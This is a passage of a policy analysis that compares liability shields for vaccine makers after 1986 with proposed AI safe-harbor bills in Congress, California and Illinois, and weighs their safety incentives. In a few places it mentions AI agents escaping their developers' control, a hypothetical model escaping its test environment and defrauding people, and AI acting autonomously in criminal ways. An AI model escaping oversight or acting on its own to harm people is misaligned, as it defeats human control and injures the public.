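The 1986 act could have made vaccines less safe by reducing manufacturers' legal risk from selling an outdated product. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative think tank, claims that the act removed manufacturers' economic motive to ensure safety by separating vaccines from responsibility for damages. That goes too far, because a company still pays for a contaminated batch and still loses sales if a vaccine turns out to be dangerous. The whooping cough and polio vaccines that American children receive today also cause fewer serious reactions than those used in 1986. These improvements might have come sooner if families had been free to sue over design, but there is little evidence on that question.

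### Who makes a manufacturer improve its vaccine?

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), which barred design-defect claims over vaccine side effects, the justices disagreed about incentives as well as the word "unavoidable." Justice Scalia accepted that design-defect suits prompt better designs and compensate the injured, but he argued that Congress had provided other ways to do both. The fund compensates people, and he listed several means of improving designs: the health secretary's duty to promote safer vaccines, the National Vaccine Program, the reporting of reactions, a monitoring project with eight health care organizations, and the FDA's power to revoke an unsafe vaccine's license. He doubted Justice Sotomayor's view that the agencies couldn't spur enough innovation alone, but he called it beside the point because the Court was only working out what Congress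 had chosen.

By 2011, parts of that list were not being carried out. The task force for safer vaccines had disbanded, and the department had apparently never sent Congress its reports.

Sotomayor argued that neither regulators nor competition replaced a manufacturer's duty to keep improving its vaccine. The FDA checks whether a vaccine is safe and effective, not whether the company could have designed a safer one. It considers only the vaccines that companies submit, and it can't revoke a license just because a better design has become possible. The government's lawyer told the Court that the CDC compares vaccines already on the market, but the CDC doesn't issue licenses and can't order a company to change a design. Competition is weak too, because most childhood vaccines have only one or two makers. She concluded that the ruling left a "regulatory vacuum," and worried most about vaccines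 already on sale.

Her description of the FDA's powers is hard to dispute. Federal regulators approved Lederle's whole-cell whooping cough vaccine in 1948, and Wyeth, the company's later owner, kept making it until 1998.

It is less clear that lawsuits would have pushed companies to make safer vaccines. Justice Breyer, who agreed with Scalia, cited government figures showing that 99.8% of people who win in the compensation program accept their awards. The families left to sue are therefore mostly those the program has turned down, often because it found that the vaccine didn't cause the injury. Their suits would make a company pay for harm its vaccine probably didn't cause, which would do little to help it design a safer one. Breyer's argument is weaker for an injury that nobody has yet linked to a vaccine. Sotomayor pointed out that a family can demand a company's internal documents in a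 lawsuit but not in the program.

Philipson and colleagues make an economic case for the shield. In their model, the FDA sets a minimum level of safety and tells buyers that the product meets it. If that minimum is higher than the level lawsuits would produce, lawsuits add no safety and raise the price, as a tax would. The model depends on the minimum staying high. It may well be high when a vaccine is new, but a license granted in 1948 put little pressure on Lederle forty years later.

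### The complaint that the ruling broke the 1986 agreement

The National Vaccine Information Center, formerly Dissatisfied Parents Together, joined a brief asking the Court to rule for the Bruesewitz family. Its leaders complain that the ruling broke the 1986 agreement. In their view, parents accepted the compensation program on the understanding that they could still sue a company that could have made a safer vaccine.

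There is good evidence for that understanding. In 1987 a House committee wrote that, while drafting the act, it had rejected an amendment saying manufacturers would not be liable for failing to develop a safer vaccine. The committee said the courts should decide which side effects were unavoidable. The same year, Lederle's president asked Congress to amend the act to bar design-defect suits against manufacturers over licensed vaccines. He may only have wanted certainty, but the request suggests he didn't think the act already barred them.

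The 1986 House report advised families who couldn't prove a manufacturing or warning fault to use the compensation program instead of the courts. Scalia gave the 1987 report no weight because it came after Congress had voted on the act's wording. But the manufacturers' protection couldn't take effect until Congress passed a tax to fund the program, which it did in 1987, so parents had reason to treat the two laws as one deal. They have a fair complaint about the politics, even if Scalia's reading of the text is defensible.

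In 1985, the American Academy of Pediatrics supported keeping some manufacturer liability, but it later sided with Wyeth in the Supreme Court. It warned that lawsuits over vaccine design could halt the production and development of childhood vaccines.

The three changes below all happened before the 2011 ruling settled the dispute over design claims, so they show how companies and regulators behaved under partial protection from lawsuits.

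### Three vaccines that left the market

| Vaccine | Main measured harm | When a safer option existed, or the harm appeared | When American children stopped getting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-cell whooping cough (in DTP) | Convulsions after about 1 in 1,750 doses | Japan adopted an acellular vaccine in 1981 | Mostly after 1997 |
| Live oral polio | Paralysis after about 1 in 2.4 million doses | The FDA licensed an improved killed vaccine in 1987 | January 2000 |
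| RotaShield (rotavirus) | Bowel blockage in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants | First half of 1999 | July 1999 |

Japan switched to acellular whooping cough vaccines after fear of the whole-cell vaccine made vaccination rates collapse. In the United States, the FDA licensed the first acellular vaccine in December 1991, but only for the fourth and fifth doses, because there was too little evidence that it protected infants. The National Institutes of Health then supported large trials in Italy and Sweden. The best acellular vaccines prevented about 85% of cases. Connaught's whole-cell vaccine, which American children were still receiving, prevented only 36% in Italy and 48% in Sweden. The FDA approved an acellular vaccine for infants in July 1996, and the next year the CDC's advisory committee recommended acellular vaccines for all five doses.

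The push for the new vaccine therefore came from foreign experience, public research money and the advisory committee, with several manufacturers competing to supply it. The lawsuits of the mid-1980s probably helped at the start by giving companies a reason to want a vaccine with fewer frightening reactions, but most of the work came after the number of new suits had fallen.

The new vaccine causes fewer fevers and convulsions, but its protection fades faster. Nicola Klein and colleagues at Kaiser Permanente in California found in 2012 that a child's odds of catching whooping cough rose by an average of 42% a year after the fifth dose, which would make them nearly six times as high after five years. Breyer cited California's 2010 outbreak, in which 8,383 people caught the disease and ten infants died. The vaccine wasn't the only cause of that outbreak, since whooping cough comes in cycles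 and doctors had become better at detecting it. Whether the change made children safer depends on how one weighs fewer reactions against more disease.

The live oral polio vaccine occasionally caused polio, but it was easy to give, and vaccinated children could pass the weakened virus on and so protect people nearby. Those advantages mattered less after 1979, when the natural virus stopped spreading in the United States. From 1980 through 1999, the vaccine caused 154 of the country's 162 cases of paralytic polio, or about eight a year.

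In 1997 the advisory committee changed its recommendation to two doses of killed polio vaccine followed by two of oral vaccine, and in January 2000 it changed it to killed vaccine alone. Parents had pressed for the switch outside the courts, including John Salamone, whose son caught polio from the oral vaccine in 1990.

This is the critics' best case against the shield, because a safer vaccine was on sale in the United States for about nine years before the first change, while the oral vaccine kept paralyzing people. The CDC could compare two licensed vaccines and recommend the safer one, which was the example the government's lawyer gave in *Bruesewitz*, but nothing forced it to decide quickly.

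It is unclear whether lawsuits would have ended use of the oral polio vaccine sooner. Families had been winning polio cases since the late 1960s, yet the vaccine stayed in use. A manufacturer could hardly abandon a vaccine that the government recommended and bought in bulk. However, the older killed vaccine was less potent, and the improved one arrived less than a year before the protection from lawsuits took effect. The earlier suits are therefore weak evidence of how courts would have treated a company that kept selling the oral vaccine when a good alternative was available.

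The FDA licensed Wyeth's rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, in August 1998. In the trials before licensing, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, a bowel blockage in which one part of the intestine slides into another. So did one of about 4,600 infants who received a placebo. The difference could easily have been chance. If a vaccine harms 1 infant in 10,000, a trial of that size should produce about one extra case, which nobody can tell apart from the cases that would have happened anyway.

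The harm showed up quickly once doctors were giving the vaccine to hundreds of thousands of infants. The CDC had received 15 reports of the blockage by early July 1999. It suspended its recommendation that month, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine in October. Lawsuits played no part and could hardly have gotten the vaccine withdrawn as fast.

A company more worried about lawsuits might have run a larger trial before selling RotaShield. But the FDA licensed the next two rotavirus vaccines, in 2006 and 2008, after trials of more than 60,000 infants each, even though the act protected their makers too. Regulators wanted proof that the new vaccines didn't cause the same harm, and other companies had learned what a missed side effect could cost them when Wyeth lost its product after barely a year.

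### Research after the act

Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) found that companies tested more new vaccines against the diseases the shield covered. If the shield had removed the reason to improve vaccines, they should have tested fewer. Finkelstein counted the new clinical trials that companies and research organizations started each year from 1983 through 1999. Vaccine research was growing everywhere in those years, so she compared diseases whose vaccines a policy change had made more profitable with 26 diseases that no such change had affected.

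She studied three policies: the 1986 act, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu shots. Before these policies, each affected disease averaged about half a new trial a year. Together, the policies added 1.2 to 1.3 trials a year per disease. New vaccine approvals also rose, but only after a policy had been in place for at least seven years. She found no clear increase in animal testing or patents, which suggests that companies mainly developed existing ideas rather than starting new research.

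Her main estimate combines the three policies, so it doesn't measure the act alone. Her yearly counts allow a rough separate look.

| Disease | New trials a year, 1983–86 | New trials a year, 1987–99 |
|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | 0.50 | 2.85 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| Polio | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Measles, mumps and rubella | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Average of the 26 comparison diseases | 0.09 | 0.35 |

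On these figures, the act's four groups of diseases gained about 0.8 trials a year more than the comparison diseases. Nearly all the gain came from whooping cough and from diphtheria and tetanus. Those two rows overlap because Finkelstein generally counted a trial of a combined shot once for each disease it targeted. Research on polio vaccines and on measles, mumps and rubella vaccines grew no faster than research on the comparison diseases.

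Finkelstein attributes the growth in whooping cough research to lower legal costs, which made a new vaccine more profitable. That is plausible, but there were other reasons for the research to grow in the late 1980s. Japan had shown that an acellular vaccine was practical, and Congress had backed federal money for trials. The lawsuits themselves may also have led companies to look for a gentler vaccine. Trials take time to organize, so a delayed response to the suits of 1984 to 1986 would appear in the same years as a response to the act.

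The study is evidence against the view that the shield would end companies' interest in better vaccines. It can't show that the vaccines became safer, because it measures investment. Finkelstein thought most of the research the act encouraged was probably wasted, since very good vaccines already existed for three of the four groups. Her figures also end in 1999, long before *Bruesewitz*.

### Did injuries become more common?

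DeLong (2017), in *Is “Delitigation” Associated with a Change in Product Safety?*, concludes that products become less safe when consumers can no longer sue. A 2013 conference abstract with almost the same title, *Is de-litigation associated with a change in product safety?*, describes the comparison of eight vaccines licensed before the act with 21 licensed after it. The newer vaccines had twice as many adverse effects per person covered.

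That result is weak evidence about the law, because the two groups contain different vaccines for different diseases. A shot for teenagers, who often faint after injections, will look worse than a shot for babies even if both are equally well designed. Doctors and parents also tend to report more problems with a new vaccine than with a familiar one. Old vaccines have had decades in which a serious fault could have driven them off the market, so those still in use should look good. Following one disease over time is more informative, and vaccine injuries fell for both whooping cough and polio.

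Philipson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from DeLong. They found no evidence that vaccines became less safe, and they report that prices fell after the compensation program opened, which fits their view that liability had acted as a tax. But they could have missed a loss of safety, especially if it consisted of improvements that were delayed or never made.

DeLong (2018), in *Can ‘delitigation’ transform an industry?*, found that the stock market reacted more favorably to new vaccine licenses after the act. Returns on the vaccine makers' other new drugs also rose, while returns for drug companies that made no vaccines stayed the same. These findings don't show whether vaccines became safer or more dangerous, because shareholders would welcome lower legal costs in either case.

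All of these studies have trouble separating the act's effects from those of better safety monitoring. The government's main reporting system and the Vaccine Safety Datalink both began in 1990, two years after the liability shield took effect. Better monitoring makes a vaccine look more dangerous even if the vaccine hasn't changed. It also helps officials remove a bad vaccine sooner, which can hide any harm the shield does.

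Under a 1993 law, the federal government also began buying vaccines for poor and uninsured children. The law capped the prices the government would pay for vaccines already under contract but not for new ones, which gave companies another reason to replace old products. The law came too late to explain the 1988 jump in whooping cough vaccine trials, but it may have affected the later years of Finkelstein's study. Because the liability act covered every manufacturer of the listed vaccines at once, there was no similar American company outside it to use for comparison.

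There is no good evidence that the act made vaccines more harmful. Its most likely downside is slower replacement of older vaccines that still met the FDA's standard. Such delays can injure people, as happened with the polio vaccine, although the government's recommendation did more than the protection from lawsuits to keep that vaccine in use.

Researchers can measure vaccine safety directly, which they can't do for the risk of the worst nuclear accidents. About four million children are born in the United States each year, so a vaccine injury that affects 1 in 100,000 of them would produce about 40 cases a year, and researchers would probably notice a doubling to 80. Large releases from reactors are so rare that decades could pass before anyone noticed that their probability had doubled. Regulators can therefore learn that a vaccine has become more dangerous while they still have time to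 act. For reactors, they have to rely on inspections, near misses and calculations, so they are less likely to catch a decline in care that a liability cap might cause.

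## Which AI bills and proposals offer protection from lawsuits in return for safety duties?

In 2025 and 2026, the policy researcher Dean Ball and three legislators proposed safe harbors for AI developers. Ball made the fullest case in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The legislators were U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming and state senators Jerry McNerney of California and Bill Cunningham of Illinois. California enacted McNerney's bill only after removing almost all of the protection, and the other proposals have not become law.

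| Proposal | Harm it covers | What the developer must do | What it gets | What costs it the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's plan (2025) | Harm from a customer's misuse | Pass yearly audits by a private certifier | Immunity from tort suits | Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence |
| Lummis's RISE Act (2025) | Errors when a professional, such as a doctor, uses the AI for a client | Publish documents on how the AI works and where it fails | Immunity from suits | Recklessness or willful misconduct |
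| California SB 813, as first proposed (2025) | Any personal injury or property damage | Hold a private body's certificate when the injury happens | A complete defense | Intentional misconduct |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Publish a safety protocol and a report, and follow the protocol before release | Immunity from suits | Intent or recklessness |

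### Ball's private certifiers

Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private certifying bodies. A developer could choose one, meet its safety and security standards, and undergo an audit about once a year. In return, nobody could sue the developer over harm that a customer caused by misusing its models.

If a certified developer's model helped a criminal write software that emptied thousands of bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal but not the developer, even if ordinary care would have stopped the crime. Ball compares this to telephone fraud, where victims can't sue the phone company. But unlike a phone company, which doesn't listen to calls, an AI developer can monitor how people use its models and train them to refuse some requests. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards developers should adopt.

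Ball would leave developers liable for harm from their own use of AI. If a model escaped from its test environment and began defrauding people, the victims could sue. That exception matters more now than in 2025. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report from October 2026, mentions recent security incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control. Ball also suggests that the protection could weaken or disappear after a very large accident, such as one causing more than $500 million in property damage.

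Ball wants several certifiers to compete, because he thinks a single government regulator would move too slowly and would attract lobbying from every group that AI threatens. But competition can also encourage certifiers to be lenient, since developers choose who certifies them. American Nuclear Insurers can make demanding inspections partly because reactor owners have no other insurer to choose. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a lax certifier's license, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. The commission might hesitate, because revoking the license of a certifier that covered, say, three of the largest developers would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had been careful.

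### The RISE Act

Senator Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. Under the bill, if a doctor relied on an AI system that misread a scan, the patient could sue the doctor for malpractice but could not sue the system's developer. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish a model card describing how it tested the system and how well the system performed, along with a specification of the system's intended behavior. It would also have to warn professionals about known weaknesses, and update these documents and warnings within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure.

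This resembles the old rule for prescription drugs, under which a manufacturer normally met its duty to warn by warning the doctor. The patient can still sue the doctor, who usually carries insurance. But if the doctor was careful too, the patient would get nothing from anyone, and a doctor could read every document the developer published and still have no way to spot a particular error.

Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA. The RISE Act will expire with every other unfinished bill when a new Congress takes office in January 2027.

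### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

McNerney's bill was at first close to Ball's plan. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of the first version, Fathom also hoped to become a certifier.

California's attorney general would have licensed the certifiers for three years at a time. The committee's staff found several weak points. The attorney general couldn't change a certifier's plan, and each applicant would audit its own independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could revoke a license after a certified model caused significant harm, but this wouldn't have helped the people the model had already hurt, because the defense depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury.

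The first version was broader than Ball's plan. It covered all injuries, not just those from customers' misuse. Its only exception was for intentional misconduct, so a certified developer that acted recklessly would have kept its protection. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree, both opposed it.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit in court |
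|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats the suit, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Amended later in 2025 | The court presumes the developer took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff shows otherwise |
| Signed September 9, 2026 | Counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case |

The amended version, which Plural Policy summarizes, gave developers much less protection than the first. In a negligence case the plaintiff already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so a presumption of care changes only how much evidence the plaintiff needs. The presumption also wouldn't protect developers against a product-defect claim, which doesn't depend on carelessness.

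By July 2026, SB 813 no longer contained even the presumption. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described a bill about standards for AI auditors. The signed text, posted on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to designate expert auditors called independent verification organizations, but nobody has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

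American courts already treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, so the sentence may change very little. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls its exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favor. If the auditor found a dangerous flaw and the company released the model anyway, however, a plaintiff could use the audit report as evidence against the company.

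OpenAI supported the signed version, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the law because it would add separate California rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI's support came after the bill had lost its protection from lawsuits, which suggests that OpenAI did not insist on that protection in return for accepting outside audits. But California's audits are voluntary, so OpenAI gave up very little by supporting them.

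### Illinois SB 3444 and the largest disasters

Cunningham's bill would have protected developers only after a catastrophe. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, the text of SB 3444, covers "critical harm," which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also happen in one of two ways:

- The AI causes or materially helps someone to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
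- The AI acts without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

Both would probably exclude a human hacker who directed an AI to shut down a city's hospitals, so the victims could still sue the developer, but they would cover an AI agent that did the same thing on its own. Ball's plan would do the reverse, protecting the developer when a customer misuses a model but not when the developer's own model escapes.

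The bill applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. A developer of such a model "shall not be held liable" for critical harm if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it must also have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a report at release summarizing its tests and how it dealt with any risks they revealed.

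These conditions are easy to meet. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of seven subjects, such as how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, protects the model from theft and watches for harm after release. The bill sets no minimum for any of them. For example, the protocol must say whether the developer uses outside testers, but the developer doesn't have to use them. The developer can redact trade secrets. No state official reviews the protocol, and nobody audits it. The developer has to follow the protocol only before release, so it would apparently keep the shield even if it neglected the monitoring it had promised to do afterward.

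A developer could avoid some of this work. It wouldn't need a new protocol or report for a model if it foresaw no material difference in abilities or risks from one it had already evaluated. It could also qualify by having a similar protocol and agreeing either to follow the European Union's safety requirements or to let a federal agency test its models. The bill also treats a developer as compliant if it follows a similar law in another state.

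California already had a similar law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The safety duty would therefore have come before the Illinois liability shield, as it did with nuclear power, and a developer that obeyed California law could probably have claimed the shield without doing anything new.

### A careless developer under SB 3444

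Suppose a developer promises, in a published protocol, to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It tests its latest model, finds little danger and publishes the result. But its engineers were in a hurry and tested the model without the web search and laboratory software that customers will be able to connect to it. A reasonably careful developer would have noticed the omission. After the release, terrorists use the model to make a pathogen that kills 150 people.

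Under ordinary negligence law, the families could sue, but they would have a hard case. They would need to show that a proper test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have prevented the attack. The developer would argue that the terrorists caused the deaths. A jury could still find for the families, and that possibility gives the developer a reason to test properly.

The families would lose at the start under SB 3444. The deaths pass the bill's threshold and came from a biological weapon. The developer published its protocol and report, and it followed the protocol. It was careless but not reckless, because recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it.

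If the attack had instead killed 90 people, seriously injured no one else and done little property damage, the bill would not have applied. At an assumed $10 million per death, the developer could owe $900 million after the smaller attack and nothing after the larger one. Protecting developers only when accidents are enormous is an odd way to encourage care, since society most wants to prevent those accidents.

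If an engineer had warned a manager in writing that the test was invalid, and the manager released the model anyway, a court might well call that reckless, and the families could sue again. So a developer would be legally safer if nobody looked closely at the test, or at least if nobody wrote down what they found. Negligence law already discourages some investigation, as van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out, but under SB 3444 one memo could raise what the developer owes from nothing to $1.5 billion. The developer would also be safer with a vague protocol, because it could lose the shield by breaking a specific promise.

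### OpenAI, Anthropic and what Illinois did instead

OpenAI supported SB 3444 and its rival Anthropic opposed it (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Fortune). OpenAI told Wired that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. It also said it hoped state laws would shape a national framework. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." This is an overstatement, because the bill did not affect claims over smaller accidents.

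Two law professors told Munis that the bill was weak. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law doesn't usually require intent or recklessness for liability in highly dangerous activities, and typically ignores fault altogether. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped legislators in other states write bills that increase developers' liability, called it "pretty indefensible" to grant near-total protection in exchange for so little.

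The bill never got a committee vote before its deadlines ran out. The Senate extended those deadlines three times and then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026).

Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires audits but does not offer developers protection from lawsuits in return. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Capitol News Illinois reports that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and resembles laws that California and New York adopted in 2025.

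SB 315 creates no new right to sue, and The Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* criticizes it for this. But such a law normally leaves existing claims in place, so families in the example above could still bring a negligence suit, which SB 3444 would have barred.

Besides opposing a reduction in developers' liability, Anthropic had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, that would have increased it in a different area. Munis reports that the bill would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report serious incidents. It would also have made them liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

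### Proposals to make developers easier to sue

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, has written a model state bill that would do almost the opposite of Illinois's SB 3444. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* classifies frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like using explosives, and makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Its thresholds include 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in property damage, nearly the same as in SB 3444, though it adds up deaths and damage over a year. In the pathogen example, the families would still have to show that the model caused the deaths, but they wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and the developer would be liable even if it had tested the model perfectly.

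The bill would also prevent a developer from arguing that its AI acted on its own or unexpectedly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* describes a similar restriction in a 2025 bill, since signed into law, which stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a suit by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The institute's bill partly channels liability to developers. Businesses that only use or resell a frontier model would owe nothing under the bill, although victims could still bring ordinary claims against them. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to those businesses. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, no matter who ran the copy.

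Strict liability would help families most after an accident whose damages the developer could afford to pay. The bill would push developers to take more care, but it requires no insurance, so it could not guarantee that victims were paid. After a far larger disaster, such as a pandemic, the developer would not have enough money to compensate everyone. Shavell found that this "judgment-proof problem" is worse under strict liability.

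In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a nearly 300-page draft of a federal bill, the Trump America AI Act. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the draft would let people sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty. Plaintiffs wouldn't have to show that a better design existed if the product's design were "manifestly unreasonable." The Supreme Court barred design-defect claims against vaccine makers in 2011, so on this point the draft would treat AI developers much more harshly than Congress treated Lederle.

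Two other federal bills would let victims of hacking incidents sue the developers and operators of AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). They are the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan. Support for more liability doesn't follow party lines, since Hawley and Blackburn are Republicans and Murphy is a Democrat.

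Some Illinois legislators wanted more liability as well. The day after Cunningham filed SB 3444, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who also sponsored SB 315, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which covers defective designs, poor warnings and broken warranties.

### Safety bills that leave lawsuits alone

The main federal safety bills take neither course. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. None of the duties and powers that Crowell & Moring describe would change who can sue a developer.

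Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on October 16, also relies on regulation. CNA reports that registered evaluators would examine developers and their models and have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. CNA does not mention any protection from lawsuits.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes planned civil penalties and emergency powers, and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The announcement doesn't mention private lawsuits.

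A federal safety law could still affect lawsuits through preemption. Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws, including some of California's. Whether such a clause applied to injury suits would depend on its wording. Developers could gain protection from lawsuits this way without Congress debating it. Several appeals courts created roughly this kind of protection for smaller nuclear accidents.

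Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte, its Republican author. Her version would displace only less strict state AI laws, which makes it less likely to create an accidental shield from lawsuits. A business group, the Leadership Now Project, has asked the new Congress for AI liability rules.

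As of early December, the leading proposals in Congress imposed mandatory duties and offered no new protection from lawsuits. Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain because President Trump remains in office and has dismissed calls to slow AI down. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster, since Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments.

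### Is a conditional shield worth offering?

Supporters first argue that developers cannot know what a jury will consider reasonable care five years from now, because the field is too young to have settled practices. With a certified standard, developers would know in advance what they had to do. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* defended McNerney's original bill partly on these grounds, saying that it would make the law more predictable for developers and reward them for acting early.

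A liability shield might also produce safety information if certification required developers to investigate risks and share the results. Regulators and competitors could then learn from one company's mistake before another company repeated it. Ball adds that antitrust law can make it risky for developers to share safety information directly, so a private certifier could pass it between them.

The supporters' third argument is that a voluntary system can start before a legislature has the votes for a mandatory one. This was more persuasive in early 2025 than it is now. California, New York and Illinois have since required large developers to publish safety information, and Illinois has also required audits, all without offering protection from lawsuits in return. If legislatures can require safety duties outright, they don't need to limit victims' claims in exchange. Anthropic has also moved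 toward supporting mandatory rules. In 2024 it wanted industry and government to experiment before settling on a testing system. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests modeled on aircraft regulation, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis.

The voluntary approach also depends on developers fearing lawsuits. If suits over AI misuse are nearly impossible to win, immunity from them is worth little, and few developers will accept demanding audits to get it. If the suits are a serious threat, the shield will attract developers, but it will also deprive victims of valuable legal claims.

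Opponents worry most that developers will comply on paper without making their models safer. SB 3444 would have made this easy, because a developer could have qualified for protection from lawsuits by publishing its own summaries of tests it had designed. A better safe harbor would need outside auditors with access to the models, and some way to stop developers from picking a lenient auditor.

Standards can also go out of date, as the one behind Lederle's 1948 vaccine license did, and frontier models change far faster than vaccines. California's agency must regularly review its requirements for auditors, and Ball hopes that competing certifiers would keep improving theirs. But a developer with a valid certificate would still have less to fear from a lawsuit over a widely known danger that the certifier had missed. A presumption of care handles this better than full immunity, because a family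 could overcome it by showing that the standard was out of date.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff raised the more basic objection that immunity makes injured people "absorb losses for which they are not responsible" and gives the company less reason to avoid causing those losses. The nuclear and vaccine laws at least provided another source of money when they limited lawsuits. Under the RISE Act, injured people would have to rely on the professional's liability, and a professional who was careful would not be liable. Ball's plan, the original SB 813 and SB 3444 set aside no money, so the families of the 150 people in the example could sue only the terrorists.

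## Do frontier AI developers face the conditions that produced the two bargains?

Congress protected nuclear firms and vaccine makers because it wanted what they made and feared losing it. Six conditions gave those firms their bargaining power, and frontier AI developers clearly meet only two: a catastrophe could cost far more than their insurance would pay, and the government wants the technology. But investors have put huge sums into AI companies that have no liability cap, so it is hard to believe that these companies would leave the industry if they didn't get one.

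| Condition | Nuclear power, 1957 | Vaccines, 1986 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible losses exceed available insurance | Yes: about $60 million of cover against estimates of up to $7 billion | Partly: makers struggled to renew their cover, but Connaught found some | Yes for a catastrophe, no for most claims so far |
| Firms can credibly leave | Partly: suppliers could, while utilities were more likely to delay | Yes: two had stopped selling DTP, though one came back | No, except from a few risky products |
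| Few others could supply the product | Partly: few firms built reactors, but the government could have owned them | Yes: one or two makers for most vaccines | No: several developers compete, and customers switch |
| The government wants it supplied | Yes | Yes, urgently | Yes, but not from any particular company |
| A regulator sets standards to which protection can be tied | Yes: the AEC licensed each reactor | Yes: the FDA licensed each vaccine | Mostly no |
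| Harm can be traced to a producer | Yes, for a large accident | Usually to the maker, but often not to the vaccine | Sometimes, often with the developer's help |

Congress capped liability for nuclear power even though the industry met several of these conditions only partly. A missing condition makes a liability shield less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### How much insurance is available?

In its IPO prospectus, published in late October 2026, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so this statement alone is weak evidence.

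Insurers describe a similar gap between potential liabilities and available cover. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, cites specialist insurers who put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, sells up to $50 million of cover for model errors. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth." His business gives him a reason to describe a large unmet need.

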